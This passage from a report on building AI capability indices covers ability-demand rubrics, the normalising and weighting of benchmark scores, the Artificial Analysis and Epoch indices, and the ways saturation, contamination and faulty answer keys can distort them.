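- Atypicality is how unusual the question is. A system may answer a familiar question from memory because something similar was in its training data.
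- Volume is how much the question contains. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if every answer is right, are harder than one, but they need no more mathematical ability.

Each rubric describes the demand in general and then defines levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three example questions at every level. A nineteenth measure, Unguessability, runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how hard the question format makes it to guess the answer. An open-ended question can score 100, while multiple-choice questions score lower.

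Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which required 289,944 ratings. This was more than experts could realistically produce, so a language model, GPT-4o, did the rating. Zhou and colleagues then compared the levels it assigned with those from human raters, and took the agreement as evidence that the rubrics are clear.

Experts now define what level 3 of logical reasoning looks like, and a program applies the definition, whereas before they decided for themselves that a benchmark measures reasoning. This should remove much of the inconsistency that students showed when they rated benchmarks on Cohn and Hernández-Orallo's 18 facets. However, agreement between people and a language model is evidence only that both apply the rubric in the same way, and doesn't establish whether "mind modelling" is a real ability in machines.

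### One question through the rubrics

The Sally-Anne test from child psychology shows how this works. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back? The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved.

Zhou and colleagues suggest rating one question at level 4 for mind modelling, because the answer depends on keeping track of someone's false belief, and at level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Another question is a logic puzzle that gives four facts about how five groups, A to E, overlap and asks how A relates to E. They suggest it might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for mind modelling.

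The remaining demands of the Sally-Anne test are fairly easy to guess. Verbal comprehension and Volume should be low because the story is short and simple. Atypicality should be very low because the test appears in many books and articles. Unguessability should be well below 100 because there are two places to choose from, so a random answer is right half the time.

Now suppose a system's mind-modelling ability is 2. The rubrics suggest that it should fail, because the question demands 4. If it passes, it may have remembered the answer, since the question's Atypicality is low, or guessed it, since its Unguessability is also low. Neither requires understanding beliefs, but a plain benchmark score would count the answer as a success in social reasoning.

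### Profiles and predictions

Zhou and colleagues measure a system by running it on all the questions and plotting how its success changes with the level of each demand. They summarise each of the 18 curves as one ability level, and these levels form the system's profile. In their simplified example with four abilities, a system with levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question requires 4.

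A system's profile depends on its own answers and the ratings of the questions, so adding or removing other systems doesn't change it. This is an advantage over methods that extract abilities from statistical patterns across many systems. The scales also have no upper limit, which should keep them usable as AI improves. But the upper levels still need hard enough questions, and a system that answers every available question correctly will have no clear ability level.

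The demand ratings also show what benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks had too few questions across the levels of the ability they were meant to test, also required other abilities, or both. Raters struggled to agree on these problems under the Specificity and Coverage facets, and the demand ratings show them question by question. An index builder could use the ratings to pick suitable questions from many benchmarks instead of accepting or rejecting each benchmark whole.

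Across the 15 language models tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that work through a long chain of reasoning before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at quantitative and logical reasoning, at learning and abstraction, and, more surprisingly, at mind modelling.

In the most demanding check, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model for each system, which they call an assessor, to predict from a question's demand levels whether the system would answer it correctly. They compared it with assessors that used the question's text, either through a numerical representation or by fine-tuning a language model. The assessor that used demand levels predicted better, and its advantage was especially large on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training. An average score can't predict which questions a system will answer correctly. DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on the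 AIME mathematics examination implies the same chance of success on the easiest problem as on the hardest.

This is the best evidence so far that experts' descriptions of abilities capture something that matters for AI performance, but it has limits. The predictions came from the trained assessor, which Zhou and colleagues consider a better predictor than a direct comparison of profile and demands. The predictions therefore support the ratings of the questions more directly than the profiles, which are what an index would publish. Zhou and colleagues also expect Atypicality, Volume and Unguessability, none of which is an ability, to account for an important part of the predictability. The rubrics adapt only seven of the 14 abilities in the older list, leaving out those that don't apply to language models, such as auditory processing, so an index that covers nursing or plumbing would need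 a much broader set.

### Do human categories suit machines?

All of these mappings except the French and US one sort AI performance largely by abilities that psychologists or teachers recognise in people. This makes sense because readers understand the categories and job descriptions already use them. Zhou and colleagues admit in the supplement to the *Nature* version that every taxonomy of abilities reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it.

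Evidence from human testing also supports the categories. Over more than a century, psychologists have found that people who do well on one reasoning task tend to do well on others, and they grouped tasks into abilities largely by such correlations. Hernández-Orallo points out that the correlations may be specific to humans. One human ability can include two quite different processes just because people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

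Machines have often done well at one task while lacking other abilities that a person who did as well would usually have. When researchers built AI systems to solve problems from IQ tests, the systems did very well but could do nothing else. Chess programs beat nearly every grandmaster, but robots still have trouble picking up a chess piece in ordinary lighting, which a young child does easily. The order of difficulty can also reverse between people and machines. Graham notes that people usually find speech easier than text because it doesn't require literacy, whereas AI systems usually do worse with speech.

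Some of these objections have weakened, including the objection that "AI" could solve two tasks only in the sense that a different system solved each. That no longer holds for language models, since each of the 15 in the general scales study answered questions from all 63 tasks. Researchers can now at least test whether a single system's success on some tasks predicts its success on others, as it does for people.

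Zhou and colleagues cite two studies that looked for common factors behind the benchmark scores of many language models and reached conflicting results. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilic and colleagues found only one, which would suggest that a model good at one thing tends to be good at everything and that separate indicators add little. Such results depend heavily on which models and benchmarks are analysed, so both findings could be correct for their own data.

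The general scales give some support for separate abilities, because knowledge and reasoning respond to different changes in a model. They also suggest that the boundaries between human abilities may be in the wrong places for language models. Long chains of reasoning improved both social understanding and logic in these models, though psychologists have reasons to treat the two as different abilities. Zhou and colleagues also report only moderate correlations between their dimensions, which they take as a sign that the abilities may be distinct. But those correlations are between the demands of questions, so they show that a question can require logic without social understanding, not that a model can have one without the other.

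I would keep the human categories, mainly because no one has proposed a machine-based set that a policymaker could use, but each category needs its own evidence that success on one task carries over to others. Some of that evidence now exists for language models answering written questions, but most of the evidence for robots suggests that success does not carry over. In HEART-MET, robots used a pre-programmed motion to pour liquid from a familiar container and succeeded every time, but they did much worse when the container varied.

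## How are many benchmark scores turned into one number?

Once experts have chosen benchmarks and matched them to capabilities, they have a table with a row for each AI system and a column for each benchmark, usually with many scores missing. To get one number per system, they have to put the scores on a common scale (normalising), decide how much each benchmark counts (weighting) and combine the results (aggregating). Any of these steps can change which system ranks highest.

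### Putting scores on a common scale

The 2008 handbook on composite indicators by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes several ways to normalise scores. Builders can rank the systems, which is simple but loses the distances between their scores. They can also measure how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the average, or use min-max scaling, which gives the worst system on each test 0 and the best 100, and places the others proportionally in between.

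Min-max scaling makes each system's result depend on which other systems are in the table. Suppose scores run from 80 to 90 on one test and from 20 to 80 on another. System C scores 90 and 50, and system D scores 80 and 70, so D has the better raw average, 75 to 70. After scaling, C has 100 and 50 while D has 0 and 83, so C leads by 75 to about 42, because the ten-point difference on the first test now covers the whole range. Then a weak system joins the table with a score of 40 on the first test. D's scaled score on that test rises from 0 to 80, which puts D ahead again, by about 82 to 75, even though the raw scores of C and D haven't changed.

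Fixed end points avoid this problem. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes an index of ten measures, each with a lower anchor, such as a well-tuned baseline system, and an upper anchor, such as a team of experts. Results are rescaled so that the lower anchor is 0 and the upper anchor is 1, and results outside that range are set to the nearer of the two. But the designer has to choose the anchors, and that choice implicitly weights the measures. Halving the distance between a measure's anchors makes every improvement on it count double.

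### Weights and means

Suppose model A scores 90, 90 and 30 on three tests that already share a scale, and model B scores 68 on each. Four reasonable rules give these results:

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 70 | 68 |
| Arithmetic mean, third test counted double | 60 | 68 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | about 62 | 68 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 68 |

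A leads only under the first rule. The rules differ in how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, which the handbook calls compensability. An arithmetic mean allows full compensation. In the handbook's example, a country with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 has the same arithmetic mean, 6, as a country that scores 6 on all four, but its geometric mean is only about 2.1.

With the geometric mean, a high score partly compensates for a low one. A scores 90 on the first test and 30 on the third, so an extra point on the third is worth about three on the first. Even so, A would overtake B again if its third score rose to 39, which is still poor. Taking the lowest score instead allows no compensation.

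How far a high score on one benchmark should make up for a low score on another depends on what readers will do with the index. A company that can send its coding to one model and its translation to another has little reason to penalise a lopsided model, but a hospital choosing a robot to lift patients has good reason to, because understanding speech perfectly doesn't make up for dropping someone. Chojecki uses a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. However, unless the designer sets a minimum score for each component, a geometric mean is zero whenever any component is zero, so a chatbot with no body would score zero overall on an index that included physical skills.

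According to the handbook, the weights in an arithmetic mean set the trade-offs between scores, though they are often read as statements of importance. If reading has twice the weight of dialogue, a one-point gain in reading offsets a two-point loss in dialogue. In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion argued that people who build composite indices rarely tell users what trade-offs they have built in, let alone defend them.

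*Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) shows how easily even an index's builders can miss the tradeoffs its formula creates. The United Nations' index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 the UN replaced its arithmetic mean with a geometric one so that strength in one area could no longer fully offset weakness in another. Ravallion found that the change also greatly reduced the implicit value of a longer life in poor countries compared with rich ones. A poor country where life expectancy was falling could still improve its index with a little economic growth. So a geometric mean isn't necessarily more humane, and its tradeoffs are harder to see because they change with the scores.

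*Beyond headcount and human capital* (Shin, 2026), which builds an index of countries' productive capacity, treats this as the standing objection to any composite. In response, it states the trade-off as a formula, publishes the components next to the total, and recomputes the results under 27 alternative rules. The handbook recommends much the same. An AI index could do all of this with little extra work. If model A leads under one rule but falls behind under three others, the index should report that alongside the ranking.

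### A weighted average: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, is a plain weighted average. The current version, 5.0.1, combines nine benchmarks. The last column of the table gives the leader on each benchmark when version 5 launched on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

| Category | Benchmark | What models have to do | Weight | Leader at launch |
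|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across office software | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software projects | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a command-line terminal | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
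| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts and admit ignorance | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Hard academic questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The company picks the tests and sets the weights itself. The weights are round numbers, which suggests judgement more than calculation. It explains some of the changes by how people use the models. In June, for example, it gave more weight to "agentic" tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Scoring within the tests also involves judgement. Three language models judge parts of AA-Briefcase, and the company replaced them with newer models in September.

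AA-Briefcase results are also normalised. They are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and reflect how often a model's work beats that of others. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 500 or less counts as 0 and one of 2,500 or more counts as 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812 becomes 0.656, which contributes 9.8 of a possible 15 points to its index. With these settings, 20 Elo points on AA-Briefcase add as much to the index as three percentage points on GDP.pdf.

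The weighting within AA-Omniscience is more debatable. Accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding false answers has 5%, so one extra percentage point of correct answers raises a model's score as much as a two-point cut in its hallucination rate. That could be reasonable for a trivia chatbot, but a hospital would probably want a much larger penalty for false answers. Artificial Analysis publishes all the weights, so any reader can work out these trade-offs, although few will. Ravallion's objection therefore applies only in part.

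The index is weakest for comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis has used nine versions of it in 2026 alone. The June announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026) lists nine benchmarks for version 4.1, none of which carried over unchanged to version 5. Replacing some of them was sensible because they had become too easy to separate the best models. But the leading score was 60 in June, for Claude Fable 5, and 58 in October, for Claude Opus 5.5. Plotting both scores on one chart would make the best models appear to have become slightly worse.

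A new version can also change the gaps between models. An "open weights" model is one that people can download and run themselves. By the company's count, the best of these was three points behind the leader under version 4.3 and 12 points behind under version 5. The 12-point figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the company counted as open although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that people could already download were 26 points behind. From the published scores, about seven of Kimi's 12 points come from two tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, one of them new and the other a replacement. The wider gap could still be more accurate, because some 60% of version 5 uses private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to tune models to the tests. But the jump from three to 12 mostly reflects the change of version, so it isn't evidence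 that open models fell behind in October.

An index can keep its history if its makers run old models on each new set of tests, but this is expensive. Globaia had used the Artificial Analysis index to chart the race between AI developers, but dropped it in November because version 5 covered only the newest models. The economists Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) had the same problem in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They needed capability figures that were comparable from 2024 to 2026, so they fitted their own statistical scale to Artificial Analysis's individual benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis now offers such a scale, the Progress Index, alongside the weighted average.

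### When the tests disagree about the order

Weights matter so much because the tests rank models differently. Six models each led at least one of the nine tests in version 5, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 despite being 12 points behind overall. One alternative is to ignore the size of the scores and combine only the rankings, as if each test were a voter. This removes the need to normalise scores but introduces the problems of voting systems.

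In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking can always meet three modest conditions. If all voters prefer one candidate to another, the final ranking should place that candidate higher. No single voter should dictate the result. And the order of two candidates should depend only on how voters rank those two.

Average rank, a common way to combine tests, violates the last requirement. In the earlier example, model A comes first on two tests and second on the third, so its average rank is 1.33 and model B's is 1.67. Suppose two more models are added, one scoring 50 on every test and the other 45. Both are worse than B on every test, but they beat A's 30 on the third test and push it down to fourth there. A's average rank falls to 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

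Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for this effect in seven collections of tests that average scores and 11 that combine rankings. For each, they measured diversity (how much the tests' rankings of the models differ) and sensitivity (how much the final ranking can shift after changes that ought to be irrelevant). The more diverse collections were more sensitive, and many existing rankings were highly unstable. A collection is most stable when all its tests rank the models alike, but then any one of them would give the same ranking. This trade-off is awkward for capability indicators because the OECD and others want them to cover every key aspect of AI.

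Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) later argued in *Beyond Arrow* that the impossibility often comes from unusual patterns of disagreement, and that sensible combined rankings exist when the patterns are more orderly. In politics, for example, majority votes between pairs of candidates produce a consistent order if all candidates can be placed on a line from left to right and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite position. Each set of benchmarks has to be checked for such a pattern.

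In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, and the benchmarks then agreed much more closely on how the models ranked. Much of the usual disagreement between benchmarks may therefore reflect how well a model's earlier training happened to prepare it for a particular test. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to measure models' underlying potential, but it helps a labour ministry less, because employers use models as developers release them.

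Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of actual scores, because they use the distances between scores as well as their order. If each benchmark's scale has fixed end points, adding a weak model can't reverse the order of two other models. But the ranking then depends on how each benchmark is scaled, a problem that Epoch's approach tries to solve.

### A fitted scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

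The Epoch Capabilities Index jointly estimates how capable models are and how hard the benchmarks are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Most of them work at the research group Epoch AI and the others at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They adapted the method from item response models, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams.

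According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before combining the scores, Epoch rescales each benchmark so that random guessing earns zero. On a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gets 25%, a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch also corrects for known errors in the benchmarks. Checks of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version's main tiers. The best possible raw score was therefore 57%, so Epoch adjusts a raw score of 40% to about 70%.

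Epoch then takes each model's best score on each benchmark across settings, such as how long the model may reason, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. These settings matter a lot with current models. On the Artificial Analysis index, which lists settings separately, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs ten times as much. Taking only the best score hides both differences. It also slightly favours models that people have tested in many settings, since luck tends to inflate the highest of several noisy results.

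The core of the method is a formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how steeply the score rises with capability. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% as capability rises.

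Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives figures for two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. GPT-5's capability is 150, which is 4.6 above that difficulty. For ARC-AGI, multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, so the expected score is 1/(1 + exp(−0.97)), or 72%. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 59%. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points on WeirdML.

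The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate a model's capability from its benchmark score. A model tested only on WeirdML that scored 59% and a model tested only on ARC-AGI that scored 72% would both be rated about 150, so the 13-point difference in their raw scores would not reflect a difference in estimated capability.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so Epoch's program searches for the values that best fit all the scores. This works because the benchmarks have models in common. Suppose researchers ran older models on tests 1 and 2, and newer models on tests 2 and 3. Test 2 then connects the two groups. If the newer models beat the older ones on test 2 but still do badly on test 3, then test 3 must be hard, and the older models would probably do worse on it. A series of overlapping tests can connect models released years apart in the same way.

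The fit does not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues used a benchmark instead, giving WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI warns that only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Existing scores can also shift slightly when new results are added, because the program refits everything at once.

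The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval, and the interval matters more than the decimal places of the average. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to compare 12 AI agents on 48 computer-science research tasks, and found that the intervals distinguished only agents whose scores were far apart.

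### What experts still decide

The benchmarks that distinguish best between models have the most influence on Epoch's index. A program identifies them, so no panel sets the weights, but people still make the choices that determine what the number means.

The people who build an index choose which tests enter it. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. Its list includes several sets of mathematics problems, many coding tests and some chess puzzles, but nothing that involves a physical robot. It also left out tests scored with Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The choice of tests also affects how much each skill counts. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark arbitrarily into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, although the questions would be the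 same. If researchers publish five mathematics tests for every test of negotiation, the "general capability" score will favour mathematics even if nobody decided that it should.

A second choice is to assume that a single number can describe each model. Ho and colleagues say this assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. The formula still works fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But its errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found two main components in nearly the same data, a general one and one Burnham called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The index leaves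 out this second component, which would matter to a buyer choosing a model for image work.

Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which helps, but someone still has to decide which domains are worth separating.

The formula also gives all benchmarks the same S-shaped curve. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and software tasks should all respond to general capability in the same way. The available scores are often too few to tell one curve from another. Assuming the same curve probably has little effect on the order of the models, but it might change the distances between them.

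A composite index also has to handle missing scores. Artificial Analysis mostly avoids the problem by running every test itself. The 2025 Epoch dataset had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the table was empty. Filling the gaps with zeros would lower a model's result for tests it was never given, and averaging only the available scores would favour models tested only on easy benchmarks. Epoch drops any model with fewer than four scores in the informative middle range, then applies the formula to the remaining scores without filling the gaps.

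This is better than either alternative, but it is reliable only if the missing results are unrelated to a model's particular strengths. A model that excels at coding and has published only coding results would get too high a value. Developers choose which results to announce, and Epoch acknowledges that they may pick flattering ones. To counter this, Epoch uses its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report results good or bad.

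The scale depends most on the benchmarks that connect older models to newer ones, and developers supply a larger share of the scores on those. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI prices, fitted a similar scale to 4,605 scores from Epoch's collection. Developers had supplied 26% of all the scores, but 40% of those on the ten connecting benchmarks.

### When indices agree

One way to check an index is to compare it with others, and the results usually look reassuring. Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR derives from how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Combining tests therefore seems to capture something that single tests miss.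 The comparison would be less informative today, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in its index, so some of the agreement is now built in.

In *FrontierCS 2*, the statistical model's fitted scale and the plain share of tasks passed ranked the agents in almost the same order. Every agent had attempted every task, so no results were missing. This suggests that the statistical model is useful mainly when results are incomplete, and that a simple average may otherwise rank AI models just as well.

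High agreement between indices doesn't show that they measure the right thing. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is strongly correlated with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, newer and larger AI models tend to do better on almost everything, so any two reasonable collections of tests will produce similar rankings, even if they are meant to measure quite different abilities. A shared ingredient also accounts for most of the result in Shin's study of countries, where an index that multiplied population by human capital explained 85% of the variation in national output, and adding AI preparedness raised this only to 88%.

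Different indices can also have the same gaps. The Epoch and Artificial Analysis indices both use versions of Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode, and neither tests whether a machine can help someone get dressed, so they could agree perfectly and both be useless for judging care work. Evidence that an index is valid has to come from outside tests of this kind, for example from how well the index predicts performance on real work that none of the benchmarks resemble.

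Near-perfect agreement on rankings doesn't guarantee that the distances between models are right, and many uses of an index depend on those distances. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports that the median academic paper testing language models used a model 10.45 Epoch points behind the best available at the time. A figure like that depends on the spacing of the scale as well as the order of the models.

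Zhu tested the spacing directly. Six of the benchmarks that linked old and new models showed signs that test questions had leaked into training data. Leaving them out barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the effect was large on Zhu's estimate of how fast the price of AI falls at constant quality, which ranged from about 29% to 59% a year depending on the statistical treatment and whether the six benchmarks were included. Leaving them out clearly lowered the estimate under two of the three treatments, while under the third the change was small enough to be chance. Anyone who divides such a scale into levels and says that AI has moved from level 2 to level 3 is relying on the same spacing.

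## Where do benchmark results mislead an index?

Leaked questions, selective reporting and gaps in coverage usually push an index too high, while wrong answer keys push it too low. Tests that have become too easy hide the differences between systems. These errors are in the scores before anyone combines them, so changing the formula rarely helps. Experts can fix bad questions, but they can't recover results that a developer chose not to publish.

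### Tests that become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, points out that two systems that score 99% may still differ in ability if the test can't discriminate between high performers. In a composite, saturation understates the differences between top systems and hides further progress, since a system at 98% can gain at most two points on that benchmark however much it improves.

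Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) was an attempt to stay ahead of rising scores. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI gathered 2,500 very hard academic questions from experts. Models had by then passed 90% on older tests such as MMLU, the organisers write in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the exam, models answered fewer than 10% correctly, according to Scale AI. By April 2025, the best score on Scale AI's text-only leaderboard was 18.6%. In August 2026, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) recorded 64.7% for Claude Opus 5 with tools. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 68% without tools on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

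The reasoning half of HLE-Diamond may be getting close to saturation, although the benchmark as a whole is not saturated yet. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning questions, so the difference in their overall scores came entirely from the knowledge questions, where they scored 58% and 50%.

Weaker systems benefit when an index keeps a saturated test. Agarwal and Jain found that the Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The leading developers in their survey no longer report scores on either test. An index built on those two tests would place Sarvam-105B near the front, even though it scored 11.2 on HLE with tools.

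The usual remedy for a saturated benchmark is a harder test. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index in September because of saturation. In October it removed 30 of the 70 questions in CritPt, its physics test, because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. This keeps the test informative, but it also selects for questions that are hard for current models. The new score is therefore weak evidence of how much research-level physics a model can do.

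Another option is to require consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When they had to succeed every time, across repeated attempts and closely related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. The second figure matters more to an employer who needs a routine task done correctly every day.

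Experts can't recover differences between systems that a saturated test failed to measure, though they can keep writing harder questions for as long as they know more than the systems.

### Leaked questions and training towards a test

Contamination usually means that a system's training data contain test questions or answers. The system can then recall an answer instead of working it out, which raises its score. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified partly for this reason (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

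Developers can also raise their scores without a leak by training on material that resembles the test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured this for Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Companies with models on the site can collect users' prompts. The researchers trained versions of one model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little.

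LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen in the Arena itself. That is a reasonable limit on the claim, but an index builder might well include a test like ArenaHard, and the ArenaHard score doubled with little gain in wider ability.

Developers also receive unequal amounts of Arena data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. If developers train on this data, the index will be too high for some companies and nearly right for others, which changes their ranking as well as their scores.

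One remedy is to keep the questions or answers private. Artificial Analysis has raised the private share of its index from 20% to 60% since the summer. Privacy prevents most leaks, but developers can still train on similar tasks. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more clearly how to raise scores than anyone knows how to build meaningful tests.

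Another remedy is to generate fresh questions. *VeRA* (2026) describes programs that produce new variants of existing mathematics problems and their answers. Experts checked 220 fresh items based on AIME and a harder collection, and found no errors. But only 1,733 of 2,299 candidates for harder variants passed the experts' first audit, and another 454 passed after repair.

Expert review is valuable for checking replacement questions but much less useful for detecting contamination, because a leaked question looks the same as any other. To detect contamination, experts would need access to the training data, or scores on matched old and new questions.

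### Wrong and ambiguous questions

Hard questions are difficult to check, so hard benchmarks tend to contain many mistakes. A system that correctly answers a question whose answer key is wrong loses the point, and a question with missing information may have no right answer. Both kinds of mistake lower the composite, most of all for strong systems, because weak ones would have failed those questions anyway. But a system that has memorised a wrong key gets credit for it.

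*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions in HLE. Outside specialists judged each problem, its answer and its worked solution. Several AI models then tried the problem eight times to test whether they could reproduce the answer, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Another 1,143 were repaired, using corrections that two expert teams proposed independently and that kept each question's original purpose. The other 689 remained uncertain.

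Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised version of HLE, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer was wrong. Some of the gain may have come from making questions easier, rather than fairer, by adding missing information. Using AI models to flag suspicious answers could also have biased the corrections towards answers that models tend to give. The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops models that compete on HLE. Still, the average gain is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

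HLE-Diamond is the organisers' refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Plotting its 68% score on the same line as the early scores below 10% treats some of the gain from better questions as AI progress. If this effect is similar to the one Zhai and colleagues measured, it explains only a small part of the rise. It could be larger or smaller, though, because HLE-Diamond is a different selection of questions.

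Faulty problems lower the best possible score on FrontierMath and on other widely used tests. OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If a broken task rejects every correct solution, the best possible score is about 70%.

MMLU's error rate seems much lower. Two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and looked for cases where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of the 69 disputed keys were wrong, or just over 1% of the questions. Those errors hardly matter for a model scoring 60%, but they could account for nearly a quarter of the apparent mistakes of a model scoring 95%.

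Expert review works better for faulty questions than for any other benchmark problem. Models can find suspicious questions cheaply, and specialists can then settle most of them, but more than a quarter of HLE remained uncertain after Zhai and colleagues' checks. Keeping questions private helps limit contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing them. As more tests become private, index builders will depend more on test owners to find mistakes.

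### Tools, effort and the choice of tester

A model's score depends on how long it may reason, which tools it can use and what software surrounds it. On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between low and maximum reasoning effort is 20 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In October, the top three models, each at maximum effort, scored within three points of one another. Testing one of them at a lower setting could easily have changed their order.

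The software around a model, called a harness, can affect a benchmark result as much as a new model can. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems the same ten problems in October. GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly when tested directly, for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on the same model, answered nine correctly for $1,888. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but both results are fair measures of what Astra can do, the first for a user with the model alone and the second for a well-funded team.

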